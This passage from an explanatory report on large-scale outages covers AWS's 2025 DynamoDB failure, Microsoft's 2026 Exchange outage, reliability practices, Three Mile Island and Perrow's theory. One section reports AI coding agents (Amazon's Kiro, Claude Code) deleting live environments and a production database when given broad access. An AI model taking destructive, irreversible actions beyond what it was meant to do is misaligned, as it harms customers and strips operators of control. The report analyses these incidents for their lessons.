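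The pieces also depend on each other in ways that are hard to track. An article in ACM Queue gives the example of HDFS, a system that stores files across many machines. HDFS relies on a coordination program called ZooKeeper, which relies on DNS, the internet's directory of addresses. Each waits a while for an answer and then tries again, so a delay in one can cause delays and failures in the others. An engineer might know HDFS thoroughly without knowing how long ZooKeeper waits.

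No single engineer can understand a cloud company's whole service. TSB, by contrast, could have collected its suppliers' designs and compared the settings in its two data centres. The outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in 2025 and Microsoft in 2026 show how a cloud service can fail. The main accounts of both come from the companies themselves, and there is no regulator's inquiry to check them against.

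### How AWS emptied a live address record

Late on 19 October 2025, customers lost contact with DynamoDB, a widely used AWS database, in Northern Virginia, one of AWS's data-centre regions. The fault was in the database's address. Programs find DynamoDB by looking up its name in DNS, which returns the numerical addresses of machines that can take the request. DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records in each region, and AWS had automated updating them because they need frequent changes as machines fail or new ones are added.

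In the automation described in AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, a planner monitored the load balancers and regularly wrote a new plan for which of them should serve each address. Three programs called enactors put the plans into effect. They ran independently in separate groups of data centres so that updates would continue if one enactor failed.

With invented plan numbers, the failure went like this:

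1. Enactor A picked up plan 100, checked that it was newer than the plan in force, and began applying it to one address after another. It ran into unusually long delays.
2. The planner kept writing plans. Enactor B picked up plan 150 and quickly applied it everywhere.
3. Enactor B then started a clean-up step, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
4. Enactor A finally reached DynamoDB's main address in the region and replaced plan 150 with plan 100. It had checked the plan's age only once, at the start, and that check was now out of date.
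5. Enactor B's clean-up deleted plan 100, and every address disappeared from the live record.

The deletion also prevented any enactor from applying another plan, so people had to repair the system by hand.

Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which of two processes reaches a step first. The defect had been latent until that night's unusual timing triggered it. It could occur only with more than one enactor, so the spare ones that AWS ran for reliability made it possible. If the clean-up step had been blocked from deleting a plan in use, customers would have been left with an old list of addresses, which is much better than an empty one. AWS does not explain why enactor A was so slow.

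### Why the repair took until the afternoon

Engineers traced the problem to DNS within 50 minutes and had restored all the addresses by 2.25am, a little over two and a half hours after the fault. AWS did not consider the event over until 2.20pm.

Most of the later trouble began in EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers. Running servers kept working, but customers could not start new ones. A program in EC2 holds a temporary record, called a lease, for every physical machine it manages, and renews the lease by checking the machine every few minutes. These checks depended on the DynamoDB database. While DynamoDB was unreachable, leases gradually expired, and EC2 would not put new virtual servers on machines without a lease.

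When the database came back, the lease manager had to set up so many leases at once that they timed out before it could finish, and it then put the same work back in the queue. AWS calls this state "congestive collapse" and says it had no established procedure for recovering from it. Engineers tried several remedies, and at 4.14am they began limiting incoming requests and restarting some of the managers to empty their queues. By 5.28am every machine had a lease again.

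The backlog then moved to the program that distributes network settings, where hours of changes were waiting. New virtual servers need these settings to communicate, so some started without a working connection. The system that checks the health of load balancers put new servers into use before their settings had arrived, so its checks sometimes failed on healthy equipment. It repeatedly removed this equipment from DNS and put it back when the next check succeeded. This overloaded the checking system and set off an automatic failover, which took more working capacity out of service. Engineers ended the connection errors at 9.36am by turning the failover off.

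Other safeguards had been built for a different kind of failure. AWS's support site switched to another region as planned. AWS had designed the site to bypass a program that supplies account details if that program failed to respond, but the program responded with invalid answers, and the site locked out legitimate customers for nearly three hours. The outage also affected customers in other regions. Redshift, a data analysis product, looked up user groups through Northern Virginia, so for an hour and a half customers worldwide could not use one kind of login to run queries. AWS also called this a defect.

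### Failures that outlast their cause

The collapse of the lease manager was a metastable failure, in which a system stays broken after the original cause has gone. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) describes this class of failures, drawing on a decade of experience with very large systems. *Modeling Metastability* (Haeberlen, 2025) explains that after an ordinary overload, a system recovers its speed when the extra load disappears. In a metastable failure, the system stays slow because something in its own behaviour keeps the load too high.

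Suppose a database can handle 1,000 requests a second, in the order they arrive, and an app sends it 700. If the app gets no answer within a second, it sends the request once more, but the database still processes the abandoned one. Now the database freezes for five seconds and thousands of requests pile up. When it starts working again, every new request has to wait several seconds, so the app sends each one twice. The database now receives 1,400 requests a second, 400 more than it can handle, so the queue keeps growing even though the freeze is over.

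If the app had been sending 400 requests a second, the doubled load would have been only 800, and the queue would have cleared without help. In this example, the danger starts at 500 requests a second, half of what the database can handle. Between 500 and 1,000, the system works normally until something disrupts it. Engineers can then restore it by turning away enough requests or by emptying the queue, and AWS did both.

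According to Bronson and colleagues, the root cause is often a feature that makes a system more efficient or reliable. Retrying improves reliability because it usually gets users past a brief fault. Efficiency matters because a company could avoid the danger in the example only by leaving more than half of its database idle, which few would pay for.

AWS's lease manager fits the definition of a metastable failure well. Its trigger had gone by 2.25am, but it was still stuck almost two hours later. The empty address record was not itself metastable, because its cause was still there until people repaired it.

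Metastable failures seem to be fairly common among large outages. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) found 22 of them in public incident reports and counted at least four among 15 major AWS outages over a decade. These counts cover only incidents that organisations chose to write up.

Brooker (2021), an AWS engineer, welcomed the work of Bronson and colleagues but thought they exaggerated its novelty, because people in control systems, health care and operations research knew these problems well. He is probably right about the general pattern, but knowing it does not make the next case easy to spot, and Bronson and colleagues consider protection against unknown metastable failures an open problem. Five months before the AWS outage, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) used a simple example in *Analyzing Metastable Failures* to show how engineers can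 build a model that predicts when a service is vulnerable. But engineers first have to suspect the right part of the service. AWS already tested EC2 at large scale, but it announced a set of tests for lease recovery only after the outage.

### How Microsoft's failure spread from server to server

On 12 November 2026, people in 74 countries had trouble with Microsoft 365, which includes Outlook email, Teams meetings and shared documents. Some doctors could not send patients changes to their medication, according to press reports collected in *Microsoft Outage* (Tsai, 2026). Microsoft said neither a cyberattack nor AI was involved.

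Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the outage to a latent defect in Windows. The defect affected the gateway servers that carry traffic to Exchange Online, the email service behind Outlook, but only in a configuration that Exchange Online used. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the defect arrived in a July update, which passed its load tests and then ran worldwide for over three months without trouble.

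The defect caused lock contention. Programs use locks to stop two tasks from changing the same data at the same time, so a task that needs locked data has to wait. A processor with more cores can run more tasks at once, and more of them may wait for the same lock. On Microsoft's gateways, this contention used up a server's processing power and memory until the server stopped responding.

Microsoft's defect was worse on newer, more powerful machines, but its load tests had concentrated on weaker machines with fewer cores. This is usually sensible, because an update that runs well on an old server should also run well on a new one. TSB had reasoned similarly about its two data centres.

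Three conditions exposed it. The gateways had lost nearly 14% of their capacity, an automatic system had moved Teams traffic onto them, and North American traffic was reaching its daily peak. Microsoft says the gateways could normally have handled all three together. Its preliminary report attributed the lost capacity to an unrelated issue the day before, but its final report attributes it to planned maintenance. The correction matters somewhat because a company can choose when to do maintenance.

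When a gateway failed, another automatic system sent its traffic to gateways that still worked. If 100 identical servers share the load equally and 14 are missing, each of the other 86 carries about 16% more than usual. If another 26 fail, the remaining 60 each carry 67% more than usual, even without any traffic from Teams. The extra load makes the defect more likely to affect the next server, whose traffic then moves to those still working. At the worst point, which came within two hours, more than 80% of Microsoft's gateway servers were unresponsive.

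These servers all had the same defect, so redirecting traffic spread the failure. Redirection works well when servers fail for separate reasons, but this was a common-mode failure. *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (Endicott, 2026) lists three causes: the bug, the reduced capacity and a failed containment system. Microsoft acknowledged that its automated recovery was not designed for such a broad failure. Servers that restarted failed again under the waiting traffic.

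At RBS and Knight, rolling back a change made things worse. At Microsoft, rolling back recent updates made no difference, because the faulty one was four months old. Engineers had to write a new update that restored the earlier behaviour of the Windows code. They then took groups of servers offline, installed the update, restarted the servers and gradually let traffic back in (Noureen, 2026, *Microsoft Explains Causes of Microsoft 365 Outage*).

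The first servers began to fail on the evening of 11 November, New York time, but Microsoft took about 15 hours to realise that it had a larger problem. It needed roughly another 15 hours to find a fix and start installing it, according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft bug undetected since July triggered worldwide outage* (2026). 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* reports that Microsoft declared the incident resolved on 14 November, after clearing a backlog of email.

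The servers collapsed repeatedly as they returned to service, which looks like metastable failure. The case is less clear than the one at AWS because the defect was still on the servers, so they could have failed again at the next peak even after a temporary cut in traffic.

### Budgets for failure

Companies that run services like these don't expect to understand them completely. *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), a book by Google engineers, explains one way to manage this. A team sets a target for the service, such as working 99.9% of the time over 30 days. That target allows about 43 minutes of failure, which is called the error budget. If a bad release causes 30 minutes of failure, the team can keep releasing changes but has only 13 minutes left. If the budget runs out, the team stops releasing changes and works on reliability.

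A perfectly reliable service would be far too expensive, so a company sets an error budget, which is the amount of failure it will accept. The budget settles arguments between people who want to release new features and people who want to keep the service stable, and it does not require anyone to predict what will fail.

DynamoDB was unreachable for almost three hours, which would use up four months of a 99.9% error budget. *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* (Redmond, 2026) gives Microsoft's official figure for its outage as 23 hours and 50 minutes, or 33 months' worth. This counts every minute as a complete failure, which overstates the loss because many customers had partial service for some of that time. An error budget is a poor guide to disasters like these because it measures only failures that have already happened. Microsoft's July update would have used none of it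 in August, September or October. RBS's overnight run had a similarly reassuring record before 2012.

### Releasing slowly and keeping faults apart

Operators try to catch bad changes through staged release, installing an update on a few machines and watching for errors before extending it to more. A feature flag, a setting that turns new code on or off, lets them withdraw it quickly. Both methods work best on faults that appear soon after a release. Microsoft tests changes in its laboratories and on small parts of its network before installing them widely, but staging would have caught the July defect only if the early machines had powerful processors and a very heavy load. The AWS race condition depended on timing, so engineers had no new release to watch.

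A second defence is to divide the service into cells, each a self-contained copy that serves some of the customers. With 20 equal cells, a fault that stays in one affects about 5% of customers. AWS's regions work a little like very large cells, and they limited the damage in October 2025. Customers who kept copies of their data in other regions could still use those copies, although updates between regions fell behind. But AWS used a single plan for all of Northern Virginia because this made capacity much easier to manage. Redshift logins failed in other regions because of a connection between regions that should not have been there.

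Isolation conflicts with another common safeguard, which is rerouting traffic away from failed machines. A strictly isolated cell cannot use its neighbours' capacity, so its customers lose service when it fails. Microsoft's gateways could take on traffic from Teams and from each other, which presumably kept many small faults from affecting users. On 12 November, the same rerouting allowed one defect to reach most of the fleet. An operator can compromise by limiting how much traffic can move, although some customers then lose service that a working server might have given them.

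AWS is limiting how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail. This should help when the checks are wrong, as they often were on the morning of its 2025 outage. It would have done little in Microsoft's 2026 outage, because those servers really had stopped responding. Microsoft needed a limit on how much extra traffic each remaining server would accept.

That is called load shedding. A server close to its limit refuses some requests immediately so that it can answer the rest in time. In the earlier example, the database would recover if it turned away just over 200 of the app's 700 requests and the app did not send those again. Both companies had to reduce the load during their recovery. AWS limited requests to several services and prioritised calls that somebody was waiting for over background work. Microsoft brought customers back gradually. Load shedding helped, but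 engineers arranged much of it during the outage. AWS now plans to limit incoming work automatically according to queue length.

Both outages give better grounds for limiting how much an automatic system may change before a person reviews the changes than for automating less. The spare enactors, the clean-up step and the health checks all contributed to the AWS outage, and the redirection of traffic contributed to Microsoft's. AWS even turned off its planner and enactors worldwide until it could fix them. But no team could update hundreds of thousands of address records by hand for long, and nobody publishes a report when automation moves traffic away from a dead server without customers noticing.

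### Causing failures on purpose

Hochstein (2026) argues in *Omnipresent availability risks in cloud software* that rare changes are especially dangerous because engineers have less practice with them and worse tools for making them. Engineers very rarely have to restore every lease in a region at once.

Engineers can get that practice through fault injection, which means deliberately breaking part of a working system to see whether the rest copes. Netflix popularized the idea with Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down its servers at random during working hours, when people are there to help. These tests can reveal forgotten dependencies that nobody thought to look for. They also make failures common enough that programmers design for them.

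Shutting down one server would probably not have revealed either defect. A useful test at AWS would have cut EC2 off from its database for a few hours and then reconnected it, because the lease manager collapsed during the recovery. Microsoft's engineers would have had to test high traffic combined with reduced capacity on the newer machines. Testing every combination is impractical, since even a service with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs of parts and nearly four million groups of four.

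The tests can also cause the damage they are meant to prevent. The day after Microsoft's outage began, Workday, which runs payroll and timekeeping for other companies, also had an outage. Hochstein (2026) reports in *Incidents in the news* that services at Workday's disaster recovery site unexpectedly wrote to the live databases. The trade publication UC Today attributed the outage to a test of the backup. A company that never tests its backup avoids this risk but may find that the backup doesn't work when needed. Testing on a small, isolated part of the service is safer but can miss faults that, like the one at AWS, appear only at full scale.

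### How engineers put the picture together

During an outage, engineers who each know part of the system have to work out together what it is doing. *STELLA* (2017), a report edited by the safety researcher David Woods, describes how they do this. It is based on a workshop in Brooklyn where engineers from companies including Etsy and IBM reviewed incidents they had handled.

The report points out that engineers never see a running system directly. They infer what the machines are doing from graphs, logs and messages on a screen. Each engineer's mental model of the system is detailed in some places, vague in others, and partly out of date because colleagues keep changing the system. Woods had long argued that as a system becomes more complex, any one person's model of it rapidly becomes less accurate.

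Suppose payments begin to fail on a shopping site. The database engineer finds nothing wrong with the database. A network engineer notices that connections have doubled since noon, and somebody else remembers that the payment company changed its login service that morning. None of them could explain the failure alone, but together they might guess that the site is retrying logins that the new service rejects, and test the guess by turning retries off for a minute. Adding people brings in more knowledge, but those doing the repair have to stop and brief each newcomer.

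In the incidents that *STELLA* describes, the underlying weaknesses had existed for weeks or months before a small event or slightly unusual conditions exposed them. The report calls such weaknesses "dark debt". Technical debt usually means shortcuts that programmers know about and intend to fix later, but nobody can plan to fix dark debt because nobody has seen it. The defects at AWS and Microsoft fit this description closely. *STELLA* also discusses "strange loops", in which people need the broken system in order to repair it. AWS got into one when its engineers had to restore some of their internal tools before they could continue the recovery.

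The workshop covered only a few incidents, and its attendees were already interested in the subject. It did not compare ways of handling an outage, so it is better evidence of how engineers work than of which methods work best.

Microsoft took several attempts to explain the outage in its public statements, most of which Tsai reproduces. During the outage, the company first reported that a core process was becoming overwhelmed. It then said that increased traffic was not the cause and that servers were failing automated health checks. Next it blamed an earlier upgrade of network capacity that had "surfaced following a recent network change". In its final report, the company identified the Windows defect and listed peak traffic among the conditions that triggered it. Companies choose their public words carefully, so these statements may not match what Microsoft's engineers believed at the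 time.

Microsoft found that the faulty code was only four months old and that the tests missed the defect because they used the wrong machines. These findings don't support lost knowledge as an explanation of the defect. During the outage, before Microsoft published them, Al Jazeera quoted a commentator named Goodwins, who thought the trouble was that experienced engineers had left Microsoft and taken the "corporate memory" with them. More experienced people might still have found the cause faster, but Microsoft's account doesn't settle that.

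After an outage, many companies hold a blameless review. The reviewers ask what each person could see at the time and why their actions made sense to them, rather than whom to punish. People who fear for their jobs will keep quiet about the shortcut or ignored warning that explains what happened. *STELLA* warns that some reviews are merely sanctionless, meaning that nobody gets punished but everyone still knows whom the company blames. It describes these reviews as a chance for engineers to correct their mental models, a benefit that is largely lost if only the people who were on duty take part.

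Outsiders depend on what the company decides to publish about an outage. AWS published its account publicly. Microsoft gave its preliminary report to customers and posted a shorter version publicly. Hochstein found the full text only because somebody had apparently copied it to Reddit. Microsoft also declared an internal "Code Red" (Hale, 2026, *Microsoft declared an internal 'Code Red' after historic M365 outage*).

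A review can also lead to repairs that are too specific, like those Knight Capital made after its disaster drill in 2011. The fix AWS promised for its race condition is also specific, though obviously necessary. Its plan to limit work according to the length of the queue should be useful more often, because it doesn't depend on anyone foreseeing why the queue would grow.

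## Changes made by or because of AI: Amazon and the patch failures of 2026

People had written the automation that emptied AWS's address record in October 2025. Two months later, AWS had a much smaller outage after its engineers let an AI agent change a live system. In March 2026 an engineer at Amazon's shopping site followed bad advice from an AI tool, and in November American officials blamed some of a week's outages on the rush to fix security flaws that AI models had found. The last three are among the first public cases in which AI changed a large human-built system or prompted people to change one. The evidence comes mostly from leaked documents, unnamed employees and the organisations' own statements, so it is much weaker than the regulators' reports on RBS and TSB.

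### An agent with too much access

Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon launched in July 2025 and sells to customers. Amazon also set a goal for 80% of its own developers to use it every week. In mid-December, engineers let Kiro make some changes at AWS, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment" (roughly, the servers and settings that a program runs on). Customers in parts of mainland China lost a tool for tracking their AWS spending for 13 hours, according to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*.

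Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls" and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a person typing commands. The outage affected one service in one of 39 regions, and no customers contacted Amazon about it. In a reply quoted in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, the company said that Kiro asks for permission before it acts unless someone changes that setting, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

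Amazon also disputes the Financial Times's report that AI coding tools contributed to at least two incidents at AWS, calling the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". But according to the newspaper, Amazon said that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". Both statements could be true if the incident involved only an internal tool.

Amazon is right that the permissions mattered, because Kiro could not have deleted the environment with narrower ones. A person with the same access could have deleted it too, but an engineer who knew that customers were using it would probably have looked for a less drastic option. The permissions don't explain why Kiro chose to delete and rebuild the environment, and neither account explains that choice or gives Kiro's instructions.

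Alexey Grigorev, a programmer, had a similar accident while using Anthropic's Claude Code to update a website. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a small set-up mistake on a new laptop caused the automation to misidentify which system was real. It deleted the live site, including a database with years of course material, instead of only duplicates. AWS support helped Grigorev recover the data. He wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" by letting it both plan and carry out the changes, which removed the checks that should have stopped the deletion.

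In both cases, a person made an ordinary mistake about access or set-up, and an agent acted on it before anyone questioned the deletion. Requiring approval for each destructive step would help, but some programmers turn approvals off to save time, and approvals do little to prevent mistakes if nobody reads what they are approving. One Amazon engineer told Nolan that colleagues have come to rely on AI so much that they "stop reviewing the code altogether".

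### The shopping site in March 2026

Amazon's online shop had four serious incidents in one week in early March. One on 2 March showed customers the wrong delivery times and reportedly led to 120,000 lost orders, according to The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*. Another, on 5 March, lasted nearly six hours and stopped customers from paying or seeing prices. Amazon blamed "a software code deployment" at the time, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *‘Proceed with caution’*.

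Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, then asked engineers to attend a weekly meeting that is normally optional. The briefing note, which the Financial Times saw, described a "trend of incidents" in recent months with a "high blast radius", meaning that each fault did widespread damage. It listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors and mentioned new uses of AI for which "best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established". *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that someone removed the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting.

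Amazon replied that the meeting was routine and the incidents were unrelated. It said that only one had involved AI tools, and none had involved AI-written code or AWS. According to Amazon, even that one incident had a cause "unrelated to AI", because its systems had let a user's error spread further than it should have. The Financial Times had reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior colleague to sign off AI-assisted changes, but Amazon denied having introduced new approval rules for engineers who work with AI tools. It added that the newspaper had already corrected some of its first claims.

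Much of this is more consistent than the tone suggests. A change can be AI-assisted without containing AI-written code, for example if a person makes it on an AI tool's advice. Amazon's count of one covers about a week of outages, whereas the trend in the original note went back to the third quarter of 2025, according to Roytburg. So the reply doesn't establish how many earlier incidents involved AI. The deletion doesn't either, since people may delete a claim from a draft because it is embarrassing or because it is wrong.

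The dispute over approvals may also be partly about wording. The Safety Mag reports that for 90 days, Amazon required stricter reviews and extra approvals for changes to critical systems. Such a rule would apply whether or not an engineer had used AI to write the change, so Amazon could truthfully deny having a special rule for AI.

Job cuts are a rival explanation for the outages, one that has little to do with AI. Several engineers told the Financial Times that the cuts had left their units with more urgent incidents to handle each day. Amazon cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October 2025 and January 2026, but it disputes that the cuts caused more outages.

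### Advice from an outdated wiki

Amazon acknowledged that in the one incident that involved AI, an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". The company did not publish the advice or identify the outage.

Outdated documentation misled engineers long before AI, but an AI tool can hide the signs that a page is out of date. Suppose a page from 2021 tells staff that they can safely restart a certain program at any time, and in 2024 another team makes the checkout depend on that program. An engineer who reads the page in 2026 may notice its date, or the name of a colleague who left years ago, and check with someone first. If the engineer instead asks an AI tool how to clear a fault, the tool may use the page to recommend a restart without mentioning the date or the name. The engineer restarts the program and the checkout stops working,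 although nobody has written faulty code.

Agents may therefore not be able to make up for lost knowledge by rereading all the documentation every time they start work. Rereading helps only if the documents are right, and the people who know which ones are wrong may never have written that down. The checkable knowledge that *Knowledge as Code* recommends would help. The wiki page could stay wrong indefinitely, but a test that restarted the program and then tried to buy something would have started failing in 2024.

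Large firms may be especially exposed. David Loker, an executive at CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, told Nolan that large firms' old code has less documentation for an AI to search, which makes it harder for the AI to find the context it needs. Amazon says it has updated its internal guidance. If that means correcting one page, the fix is as narrow as the one Knight Capital made after its disaster drill. Telling engineers to check an AI tool's sources before they work on a live system would be more useful.

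### More security fixes than staff could test

By autumn 2026, AI models were finding security flaws much faster than organisations were used to fixing them. Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 flaws in October, up from about 170 a year earlier, according to Wall Street Journal figures quoted in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026). *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Bank of America used 3,000 of its own staff and hired 1,000 contractors to fix flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed.

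Organisations hurry to patch because attackers have similar tools and may find the same flaws. Attackers can also use a published fix to locate the flaw on machines that don't have it yet. This makes staged release, the usual protection against bad changes, riskier because the last machines to be updated stay vulnerable for longest. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini, "We don't always have time to fully test every update".

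Even with careful testing, more changes mean more failures. The FCA found that 1.6% of British financial firms' technology changes in 2019 caused an incident. At that rate, a bank that makes 100 changes a month should expect one or two incidents. If it has to make 800, it should expect about 13, and more if its staff cut the testing short. (Microsoft bundles its fixes into one update, so the number of changes a bank makes need not have grown as fast as the number of fixes.)

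Staff in 2026 had to fix many kinds of flaw and couldn't know how long they had before someone exploited one, whereas the year 2000 teams had one kind of fault to find and a known deadline.

### Which of November's outages came from patches?

The clearest case is the loss of an internal network for classified messages at the National Security Agency (NSA) on 17 November. The NSA said only that it had suffered "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance". Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and other sources said the trouble came from patching flaws in PHP, a programming language, according to CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*.

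Clayton also gave patching as a general explanation for the week's outages. Organisations that were patching "know that their legacy systems have vulnerabilities," he said, as quoted in *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down* (Tucker and Toropin, 2026). He said that taking systems down and bringing them back up sometimes goes wrong. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, agreed that organisations were under pressure to patch everything at once. In April, he had applauded companies for sharing information and computing power to secure critical software, in *Warner Statement on Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* (Warner, 2026).

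The evidence about the banks is weaker. Warner's office told Forlini that botched patches were linked to the "banking outages" as well as to the NSA's. The Washington Sun had reported, citing three unnamed people, that bank executives told members of Congress much the same. But *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays* (Bussewitz and Sweet, 2026) reports that JPMorgan publicly blamed a software bug in an on-premises hardware system for the trouble customers had reaching their accounts on 16 November. A patch could have introduced that bug, though the bank did not say so.

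It is also unclear how many banks had outages. Forlini lists Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase. Bussewitz and Sweet report that Bank of America's own services were working, and that customers of other banks had difficulty when they dealt with Chase. If so, much of the apparent series of bank outages was a single outage at Chase.

Other organisations gave different causes. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Microsoft at first blamed its 12 November outage on two software bugs, one of which had gone unnoticed for three months. The next day, Deutscher adds, a faulty router in Arkansas disrupted radar and communications at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and airlines cancelled more than 12,000 flights. United Airlines reported a brief technical fault. Apple's technical fault followed an internal update that may have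 been a security fix.

Microsoft and the FAA both said that AI had nothing to do with their outages (Tangermann, 2026, *The NSA’s Internal Computer System for Sharing Highly Classified Information*). Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin suggested on television that AI was to blame, but his source was "one guy in the tech industry".

The fact-checking site Crosscheck rated the Washington Sun's story misleading, arguing in *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress AI Patches Caused the Outages?* (2026) that official explanations contradicted it. The objection is reasonable for JPMorgan and the FAA, but not for the NSA. Installing patches is routine maintenance, so the agency's statement is compatible with Clayton's account.

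People who accept the patch explanation still disagree about what went wrong. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, told Forlini it was "a failure of implementation" because the person approving a patch sees a recommendation but not the other systems that the patch affects. Steinhauer thinks some disruption is unavoidable during repairs, as when engineers close a cracked bridge, and hopes the number of fixes will peak and then fall. That may be optimistic for organisations with old systems. Geller (2026), in *‘What the hell is going on?’*, expects businesses to struggle to upgrade ageing computers as AI keeps finding serious flaws.

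### How often do AI-assisted changes fail?

A handful of incidents can't show whether AI-assisted changes are riskier than others. In July and August 2026, Undo, a company that sells debugging software, surveyed 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies with complex, critical software. According to *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), 81% said their organisation had suffered an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months.

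Undo's headline figure counts companies rather than changes, so it can be high even when few changes fail. Suppose a company makes 500 AI-assisted changes in six months and one in 300 causes an incident. The chance of at least one incident is then 1 − (299/300)⁵⁰⁰, or about 81%. A failure rate of one in 300 is only about a fifth of the FCA's 1.6%, which dates from before AI coding tools were common. The two surveys may define an incident differently, but the comparison shows that Undo's figure would be possible even if AI had made changes safer. Undo also has a commercial interest in the answer, and a manager may know no more than Amazon or its critics about whether AI caused an outage.

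The leaders surveyed also reported that 35% of AI-generated code goes into use before their teams fully understand it. This figure is presumably a guess, since it's hard to measure how well a team understands its code. Still, it suggests that many companies are knowingly creating what Naur would have called programs without a theory. Mark Williamson, Undo's chief technology officer, says that an engineer who has to maintain code an agent wrote in seconds may never know it as well as earlier programmers knew theirs.

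Some studies do compare AI's work with people's. CodeRabbit examined 470 proposed changes to open-source software and found about 1.7 times as many problems in the AI-written ones, as Nolan reports. But it counted problems found in review, not outages, and it sells a tool for finding such problems. The security company Apiiro found that developers who used AI introduced about ten times as many security issues as those who did not, though some of that difference may be because they wrote more code. METR, an independent evaluator with less of a stake in the result, found that human reviewers would have rejected half of the AI solutions that had passed a well-known coding test.

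All three results date from March 2026 or earlier, and coding models have improved a great deal since. A better study would repeat the FCA's count of changes and incidents and record how much of each change was AI's work.

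## Why complex systems fail: theories tested on the cases

Each of the failures so far had its own trigger, such as a missed server at Knight or two updates in an unlucky order at AWS. Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that the trigger matters less than it seems. He thought that systems with both interactive complexity and tight coupling are bound to have an accident eventually, however well people run them. Other researchers have studied organisations that seem to avoid such accidents, or have traced disasters to ignored warnings and missing controls.

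### Perrow's argument

Perrow starts from the fact that nothing people build is perfect. Equipment, design, procedures and operators can all fail, so designers add safeguards, such as backups, buffers and alarms, which cope with most single failures.

Two or more small failures can combine in a way that no designer foresaw. The combination may get past the safeguards and confuse the operators, who usually assume that something familiar is happening. If the system is also tightly coupled, the trouble spreads before they can work out what it is. Perrow calls this a normal accident because the possibility is part of the system, even though it may be very rare.

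Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, explains that such unlikely combinations occur because a large system gives them billions of opportunities. If a plant has a billion dangerous combinations of minor faults, and each independently has a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring in a given year, the chance of at least one that year is about 63%. Real plants are evidently much safer than this, but engineers who dismissed each combination as negligible would badly underestimate the total risk.

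Perrow also thought that no way of organising the staff could solve the problem. A tightly coupled system needs central control, because events move fast and only the people at the top can see the whole system. But a complex system needs local discretion, because only the operators close to the equipment can make sense of an unexpected mixture of small faults. An organisation can hardly provide both at once. Perrow found that those running risky systems usually leaned too far towards central control, which managers tend to prefer, though he accepted that a fast central response has advantages.

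He thought the only solution was to redesign the system with simpler interactions and looser coupling, even though some efficiency would be lost. If that was impossible and a failure could kill hundreds of people, he wanted society to scale the system back or abandon it.

### Three Mile Island

Perrow developed the theory from an accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at about 4am, so the generators could no longer carry heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut down automatically, pressure rose in its cooling system, and a relief valve opened to lower it. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped as steam.

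At Three Mile Island, a light in the control room showed only that the electric power used to open a valve was off, so the operators assumed the valve had shut. It stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes, according to *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, published by the campaign group TMIA. The cooling system lost over a third of its water in the first 100 minutes.

The operators had no gauge for the water level around the reactor's core, because the vessel holding the core was always full in normal operation. They relied instead on the water level in the pressuriser, a tank that controls the pressure, and it was high. To avoid filling this tank completely, they cut the flow of emergency cooling water just when the core needed it. Over half of the core melted, although the NRC says the small release of radiation had no detectable effect on anyone's health.

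Perrow counts four failures in the accident. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. Staff could easily have handled any one of them alone. Following their training made things worse. "The system caused the accident, not the operators," he wrote, as quoted in *High reliability organizations* (2019).

Yet *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (Perrow, 1981) itself describes a closely matching earlier warning. In September 1977 the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators also cut the emergency water. The plant was running at only about 9% of capacity, and they found the valve before it did any harm. An engineer at Babcock and Wilcox, which built both reactors, suggested warning every plant that had this equipment. Memos about it circulated in the company for more than a year. A colleague then raised the matter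 with the responsible manager at the water cooler. The manager said something like "it's okay, no problem" and hurried off to a meeting, and the colleague wasn't sure which problem he meant. The company sent out the warning only after the accident at Three Mile Island.

Perrow replies that such warnings stand out only afterwards. Power companies sent the regulator about 2,000 reports of safety events a year, and no operator could remember them all or know in an emergency which one applied. This argument defends the operators better than the manufacturer, which had already identified the mistake and only had to tell its customers. Perrow's main example was therefore less clearly unavoidable than he believed.

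### Safeguards that add new dangers

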